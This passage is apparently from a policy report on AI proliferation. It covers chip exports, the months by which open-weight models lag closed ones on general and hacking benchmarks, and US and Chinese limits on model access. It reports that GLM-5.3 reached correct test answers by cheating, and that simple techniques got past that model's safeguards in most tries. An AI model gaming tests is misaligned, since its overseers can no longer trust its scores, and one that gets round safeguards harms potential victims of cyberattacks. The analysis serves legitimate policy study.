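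Running existing models is easier and needs none of this. At eight Nvidia B300 chips per copy, 100,000 chips could hold 12,500 copies of Kimi K3, each able to serve many users or automated agents at once. A state with that hardware could use a strong open model on a national scale from the first day, and no foreign company could refuse a request or see what the model was doing. The ability to run models probably matters more to the risk of misuse in the next few years than the ability to train them.

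### China's offers

China has much less hardware to sell, and its own developers want more of it. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Rhodium Group described an American assumption that orders from within China would exceed what SMIC could make and leave little to export. On that assumption, American companies could set terms elsewhere without competing against a Chinese offer with fewer conditions. Rhodium was not convinced that this would last. SMIC had reportedly raised the share of usable chips on its Ascend production line from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, and still had foreign help maintaining its equipment.

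For now, Chinese companies mostly export services and models. Huawei could cut off the African customers who use DeepSeek's models through its cloud, just as an American provider could cut off its own. Chinese loans have also supported data centres abroad. Senegal, for instance, opened a government data centre in 2021 built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. But a data centre for storing government records is very different from one that can train a frontier model, and the two are easy to confuse in a list of Chinese "AI infrastructure" abroad.

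China's most visible diplomatic offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa, and describes them all as Global South countries. China wants their support in setting international rules for AI. Alongside WAICO, it is offering the 5,000 training places that Xi promised, and it hopes to recruit many more members.

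Joining WAICO gives a country no chips or model weights. But the training it offers may matter more than it seems, because a shortage of engineers limits what many governments can do with hardware they buy or models they download. The people trained could equally well build hospital software or improve cyberattacks, and there are few training places for so many countries.

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO and also among the five countries for which Washington now requires chip licences. GPPi expects the American export programme to concentrate on large, contested markets such as Brazil and Indonesia. American officials may therefore promote AI packages to a government while their colleagues delay its chip shipments because the chips might be diverted. That gives China an easy argument for its own offer, even though it cannot yet supply the same hardware.

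### Do exports bind the buyer?

Supporters of the exports argue that a country that builds on American technology will keep needing it. Chips wear out and become outdated, data centres need support, and applications written for one company's hardware can be expensive to move to another's. Washington could therefore reward a buyer with the next shipment or threaten to withhold it. GPPi expects any American administration to do so as long as American companies stay ahead, and thinks it might even demand that a country buy American models and applications in return for access to restricted chips. Supporters also argue that if Washington refused to sell, the buyer would eventually turn to China and the United States would lose the revenue and the influence.

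The UAE's turn to Chinese drones shows that buyers can go elsewhere. But the threat to do so is less credible for advanced chips, because Huawei can't currently match an offer of 300,000 of the best ones. Refusing or delaying a sale would therefore set a Gulf buyer back more today than it might in a few years, when China may have chips to spare. This weakens the case for hurrying and lets Washington ask for stricter conditions now than it will be able to later.

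Critics worry that the exports give more parties advanced AI capabilities. A recipient can run any software its contract doesn't forbid, so a data centre with Nvidia chips could run Kimi K3 as readily as an American model. The recipient can also become a supplier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, has been publishing the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. If a Gulf developer used American chips to train a much stronger model and published its weights, the customer checks at its data centres would not limit who used the model.

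The United States can also come to depend on its customers. Washington would find it hard to punish a government that has a trillion dollars invested in the United States and a part in its strategy against Iran. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks that the Gulf's arrangements with Nvidia rest on agreements between governments and would survive even if the company's chief executive left. That stability reassures investors, but it also suggests that neither side expects to walk away easily. Washington also weakens its leverage over customers by using it. When its licence order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide in June 2026, every foreign customer learned that it needed an alternative.

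Both sides have a point, because the threat of cutting off chips gives a supplier strong leverage over a country's commercial ambitions but weak leverage over misuse. A country that loses access to new chips will quickly fall behind the frontier, which is a serious threat to a government that wants a world-class AI industry. But it can keep using the chips it already has and any model it has downloaded. If an embargo were imposed in 2028, Qatar might be unable to train the best model of 2030 but could still use the best open model of 2028.

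US leverage is strongest where American companies operate the site, as they do for two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and weakest where a government's own agencies can receive chips without a licence, as the UAE's now can. G42 falls between the two. Its licence-free status comes up for renewal on 6 April 2027, and if Washington renews it without getting anything in return, other buyers will have reason to doubt that the conditions in their own agreements are firm.

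## Measuring how far third parties are behind

A government that lost access to new chips could still run the best open-weight model available, so its AI capabilities would depend on how far that model lagged behind the frontier. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for models released in 2026 range from two to eight months, largely because the testers measured different things.

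### How to calculate a lag

An open model's lag on a test is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lag with the Progress Index, a general measure of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Its lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score that high.

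The lag between the frontier and what anyone can download then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the frontier at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later. The lag at release measures how quickly a developer caught up, while the later figure measures how far behind a downloader is today.

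The measured lag also depends on which release date is counted. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. Raschka counts 95 days to the publication of the weights, while counting to the launch would give 84. The later date is better for judging misuse, because Moonshot could monitor users and cut them off until it published the weights.

All these figures describe gaps that have already closed. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points, and no open model had matched it. Past lags are a reasonable guide to how long an open model will take to match that score, provided open developers keep catching up at the same pace.

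### The British tests of July 2026

The most detailed public study of the lag is about hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

The first part used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking its encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience. Another 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at all four levels of difficulty. The lag was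 therefore 131 days, a little over four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so the lag was 204 days, or just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even at release.

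AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The open models were cheaper than the Opus models at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Comparing the models over equal numbers of attempts leaves out this advantage, but the extra attempts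 would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the steps where it usually fails.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. The testers did not adapt their set-up to the open models, which probably made those models look slightly weaker than they are. The results cover only hacking, so they support no conclusion about biology or chemistry.

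### Other estimates

Epoch AI combines many tests into a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes the average lag on it. Epoch also has a hacking index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, has tested several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking and general ability, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for V4-Pro.

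| Tester | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
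| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

The two government institutes agree on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. But CAISI found that the model lags further in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch AI's two indexes suggest that open models as a group lag further in hacking. No fixed rule can therefore convert a general lag into a lag in a dangerous skill. The three months between K3.1 Pro and Ergo are also relevant to what third parties would have without Chinese releases, which is discussed in the next section.

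CAISI calculates its overall ratings with item response theory, a statistical method that uses the record of which models solved which tasks to jointly estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. CAISI can therefore place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the higher-rated one should solve it ten times out of eleven (odds of 10 to 1).

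### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in the days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench presents a model with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact averages.

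| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests, and K3's overall hacking rating is based only on ExploitBench.

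K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's true success rate precisely, and it could be below 1 per cent or above 40. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a defended network, early failures might raise an alarm, which the simulation does not model.

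The result is surprising because K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the result. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, the training data would have contained few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is plausible but unproven, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than Z.ai did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security research firm Irregular, found a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than the open models Irregular had tested before, but it produced no verified solution on the firm's harder set of problems.

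### Why the estimates differ

A model's scores on well-known tests can be inflated, either because its developer deliberately tuned it to them or because the questions leaked into its training data. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real faults in software, CAISI measured 75 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 87 per cent for Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this private test than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old, so a lag calculated from public tests alone would have been too short.

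Old tests also hide differences between models once their scores are close to full marks. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, so the test shows no lag at all. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by comparing models on the tests that were demanding in each period, starting with simple multiple-choice questions for the models of 2023.

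How far GLM-5.3 appears to lag behind the leading closed models depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model also reached correct answers by cheating. If a model cheats on a test, its score overstates its skill and the lag looks shorter than it is.

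Testers can also underestimate a model by making too little effort to draw out its full ability. Z.ai supplies a special prompt for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left it out. The number of tokens a model may use can matter far more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handled 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of task models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress. That is longer than Lyptus's estimate of the lag, which was also 5.7 months. A tester who gave open and closed models different token limits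 could therefore badly misjudge the lag.

Even a careful measurement of one model is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with a confidence range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. An average over several models is more reliable, which is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag to any single comparison from the same index.

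Most published lags also leave out models that the public can't use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with these private models. If Anthropic was running a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally two months before Fable 5.1's release, K3.1 Pro was four months behind the true frontier when its weights were released, rather than two.

Extending a trend is risky with so many sources of error. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found that they would shrink to zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days when that date arrived, but it came from a different index. The prediction was less wrong on the Intelligence Index, where Willison reports that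 K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53.

### From lag to preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have between when a dangerous capability appears in a closed model and when it becomes freely available. The lag is only the maximum length of this window, because defenders first need access to the closed model, and once they use it to find a weakness, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it.

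Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is six months, that defenders get access after one month, and that a fix takes two months to reach users. Defenders then have three months in which anything they find can be fixed in time. If the lag falls by a third, to four months, they have only one month, a loss of two-thirds.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build complete attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models with similar abilities reached attackers. The paper dates the end of this head start, which lasted about five months, to GLM-5.3. Z.ai at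 first let only selected security partners use that model, but by mid-September CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in showing that its limited release was worthwhile. A count of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many were fixed in time, or how many of them defenders would have found without the model. Their evidence that the window has closed is stronger. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, so an attacker did not need the skill to remove the safeguards.

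The lag also differs between third parties. A criminal who can trick a closed model into helping doesn't have to wait for open weights. A company or state with a few AI servers can use the new capability as soon as the weights are public, while someone with a single gaming card has to wait until a smaller model can do the same. Defenders who plan around the published lag are therefore preparing for well-equipped attackers, and should expect many more people to gain the capability later.

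### When the lag is steady but the frontier moves

Danger can grow even when the lag is constant, because the capability that third parties receive after that lag keeps improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of task that models complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

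If open models lag closed models by 4.4 months and closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open models can do tasks of about 7 hours. After 11 months at the same lag, closed models could do 48-hour tasks and open models 28-hour tasks. Anyone with enough hardware could then download a model that can do tasks four times as long as before. Mozilla, which promotes open models, also finds that the task length of open models is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If that continued, open models would catch up within a year, and the capability available to everyone would grow even faster.

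The frontier sometimes jumps instead of rising smoothly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, higher than the earlier trend predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. After a jump, defenders have the same four or five months to prepare for a much larger set of new attacks.

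A jump can also make the lag look reassuring for a while, because it leaves open models further behind. The British institute cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months was not a prediction of whether open models would reproduce the gains of April 2026. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack once, although its weak ExploitBench score in July might have suggested that open models would take much longer to reproduce those gains. GLM-5.2, released six weeks before K3's weights came out, had typically stalled at step 11. For a company with a similar, poorly defended network, K3's one success mattered more than how many months K3 was behind the frontier.

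## Separating the race from other causes

The release of Kimi K3 isn't an effect of the race just because a Chinese company, Moonshot, built the model. If firms competed but the governments didn't (the commercial case), Moonshot might have published the same model for the same reasons. Compared with that case, the rivalry seems to add little to the spread of AI and may even reduce it. If Washington and Beijing had agreed limits (the restraint case), Moonshot probably couldn't have published it. The lack of an agreement may therefore give third parties an expensive capability about two years sooner.

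### Causes that would exist without the rivalry

The evidence is strongest for business interest. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, says DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's minds by showing that a company could become famous for publishing a model and still earn money from its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that in the American market, "people just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company.

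Cheung and Wang put more weight on national strategy. They argue that Beijing backs open weights because they help make up for China's shortage of chips and let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to published models. This explains why officials welcome the releases, but it doesn't fully explain why companies publish, since ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed under the same government and the same American chip controls. Webster points out that Beijing could stop any release it disliked, but the power to block a release is much weaker evidence that the state caused it than an instruction to publish would be.

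American companies also published strong models before they had Chinese ones to respond to. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the best closed model, while DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. SemiAnalysis rates the Llama model lower, describing it as the one that finally closed the gap with OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either way, Meta gave away a very expensive model months before DeepSeek's success.

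Research culture is harder to test as a cause. Google published the design behind today's language models in June 2017, about a month before China issued its national AI plan, so the habit of publishing research spread the essential method before either government was competing to build such models. But that habit doesn't explain why a company publishes the weights of one flagship model and sells the next only as a service.

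General technical progress lets more developers train a strong model, but it gives them no reason to release it for free. In the decade before the export controls, the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition was already halving about every nine months. This progress would continue in the commercial case, and probably in the restraint case too, though more slowly.

Laboratories in third countries would also remain. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists releases in February and March 2026 by Cohere, of Canada, and Sarvam, of India. The strongest recent example is France's Mistral Large 4, which Amazon (2026) included in the results it published with Ergo on 1 December.

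| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 59.1 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (automated work) | 57.8 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 3.1 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 39.4 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 |

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 222 days before Amazon published these scores, so Mistral's model was more than seven months behind the frontier on the three tests where GPT-5.5 did better. The lag was probably shorter on the automation test. If neither the United States nor China had published any weights, third parties might still have had a French model with roughly the abilities of early 2026, unless Mistral relied on American or Chinese releases to build it.

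### How the United States closed access in June

Rivalry can also keep AI away from third parties. The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest American example, although the rivalry doesn't explain all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose to limit Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing. A developer worried about its reputation or legal liability might have done the same in the commercial case.

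The government stepped in after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version with safeguards for the general public. Its restrictions changed three times in under three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | The public could use Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person gets either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | No customers, because Anthropic disabled both |
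| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stayed off |
| 30 June | The department lifts the requirement for both models | Anyone could use Fable 5 from 1 July; Mythos 5 stayed with selected organisations |

The June order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees but did not forbid Americans to use the models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, the government exempted organisations that it had named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those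 organisations and of Anthropic. In early July, Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad.

Officials justified the order partly by citing the rivalry. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. But the immediate trigger was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The order also shut out allies as completely as China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on these grounds as unprecedented.

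A government with no strategic rival might also have blocked a model that could help anyone break into computers, so only part of this closure can be attributed to the race. The closure lasted less than three weeks for Fable 5, but it was not the only case. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

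Defenders were among those who lost access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Defenders' head start lasted only about five months, so even a short interruption was harmful.

### Beijing's talks and the proposed tiers

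China began to consider limits of its own at about the same time. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July, said the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force.

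Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and about Washington using it against China. An American advance in hacking thus gave Beijing a reason to protect its own models. Some of that worry would exist without the rivalry, since any government would fear a tool that finds flaws in its software, but the fear that Washington in particular will use it comes from the rivalry.

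The best-developed proposal came from legal scholars, not from the ministry. At a roundtable that a Chinese court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would file paperwork with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would normally keep core national-security technology closed, or open it only within strict limits.

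Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. These rules would reduce proliferation much more than they would reduce ordinary spread, because most models would need only a filing.

The tiers were not law as of August, though Cheung and Wang think support for them is growing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the talks had not stopped the strongest releases. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could bring a clampdown, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China.

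### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without publishing the weights. It was one of the companies at the ministry's July talks, but its mixed record makes it hard to tell whether the decision was the first result of a government policy. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the model with earlier flagships, but Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed as well. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, notes that the first Max model with public weights was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, after the talks.

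A commercial motive is more likely. Chinese media had already described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between a technical team that wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and other cloud companies can't sell the model for less without the weights. Alibaba has promised smaller open Qwen4 models. This fits a strategy of using free models to attract paying customers, though private pressure from officials could have produced the same result.

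Third parties also lost little from the closure. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max may be better at other tasks, but anyone who wanted a very capable Chinese model could still download Kimi K3.1.

### Did American denial push users to Chinese models?

If the June order, which was meant to limit access, sent customers to Chinese models, it helped China spread its own technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that Washington's changes of course have "only driven more American firms to use Chinese models". The paper gives no figures, and elsewhere it attributes the models' popularity to their lower cost.

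The claim is difficult to check because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and the model's price and quality would have attracted users anyway. A rise in the use of Chinese models that month would therefore prove little. A larger rise among Anthropic's former Fable 5 customers than among similar companies that had never used Fable 5 would be better evidence, especially if those customers stayed with the Chinese model after 1 July.

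Most customers also had easier substitutes. The order left Anthropic's other models running, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available. A company that needed a replacement by the next morning could have switched to one of these without buying hardware or reviewing the security of a Chinese model.

The order may have more effect over several years. A foreign ministry that saw Washington cut off a model overnight has a good reason to want weights on its own machines. Until recently, the best available weights were usually Chinese. But any open model would meet this need, so Amazon and Mistral could benefit as much as Moonshot. By denying access, the US has probably pushed some users towards Chinese models, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how many.

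### A first estimate: about three months from Chinese releases

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on Raschka's measure, while Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had published nothing and everything else had stayed the same, the best open model would have been about six months behind instead of three, a difference of 84 days.

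This estimate assumes the releases never happened. If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, everyone who had K3.1 Pro could keep it, so third parties would lose nothing at first but would wait longer for the next improvement.

The result also depends on the date and the test. Amazon published Ergo's weights only on 1 December, and the gap between the leading Chinese and American open-weight models was probably wider the day before. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private software tasks, so the Chinese releases added nothing by that measure. But Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, which may have favoured its model. K3.1 Pro was far ahead on the science test.

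The measured lag can also depend on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If K3.1 Pro and Ergo were both four months further behind than they appear, the difference between them would still be three months. It would shrink only if the public scores of K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model, were more inflated than Ergo's.

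The true figure could be more or less than three months, because American companies would have behaved differently without Chinese competition. Amazon says it opened Ergo because customers wanted to run and adapt models themselves. But Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presents Ergo as a rival to Chinese models, which had already shown how many customers wanted open models. If Amazon and other American developers had kept their models closed without that competition, third parties might have had to rely on Mistral Large 4, which was more than seven months behind on three of the four tests above. In that case, the Chinese releases would account for at least four months.

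The effect could also be smaller than three months. If no free Chinese models had been available, an American or French company could have won most of the demand for open weights by publishing its own. Some company might have released a better model than Ergo, or released Ergo sooner. The Llama releases of 2023 and 2024 make this plausible.

#### How much of the three months belongs to the race

The three months measure what Chinese companies contributed, and most of their motives would also exist in the commercial case. If we guess that there is a one-in-four chance Moonshot would have kept K3.1 Pro closed without the rivalry, the expected effect of the race is a quarter of 84 days, or three weeks. If the chance is one in two, the expected effect is six weeks. Both estimates are too high if another Chinese company would have published something nearly as good.

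The rivalry can also slow the spread of advanced AI. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if American rules take away all its computing capacity abroad. With a twelve-month gap, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The controls would then add about three months to the average lag of Moonshot's models, which is as much as the entire contribution of Chinese releases. Other developers would partly make up for the delay, and Moonshot may not lose all that capacity.

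Compared with the commercial case, the race probably changes the lag by weeks, and it isn't clear whether it lengthens or shortens it. The safest conclusion is that third parties would have had open models about as strong as today's without any contest between the governments. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly treats the long-term future of open models as "more of an economics question rather than an ability one".

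### A second estimate: about two years from an agreement

Removing only Chinese releases is a poor test of what would happen if both countries limited their most capable models. Under those limits, third parties would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to build the same capability, and the wait would depend largely on how quickly training costs fall.

Suppose a capability costs $500 million to train today and the best-funded developer outside the agreement can spend $50 million. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, that developer can afford to train it after log(500 ÷ 50) ÷ log r years. If r is 3, that is about 2.1 years.

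The threefold rate is an assumption, and the best measurements of training costs are for simpler systems. Pilz and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training cost fell at least 3.8-fold a year between 2017 and 2021. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 13-fold is for running models, so it is an extreme case here, not a forecast.

| Annual fall in training cost | Basis | Cost after one year | Time until $50 million |
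|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Research slows under the agreement | $250 million | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | Better algorithms alone, from the image-recognition trend | $200 million | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | Assumed | $167 million | 2.1 years |
| 3.8-fold | Image classifier, 2017–2021 | $132 million | 1.7 years |
| 13-fold | Cost of running models, as an extreme | $38 million | 11 months |

If an agreement held, 1.7 to 2.5 years seems the most reasonable estimate of how long third parties would wait for a $500 million capability. They now get a new capability about three months after it appears in a closed model, so the agreement would add roughly 18 to 27 months.

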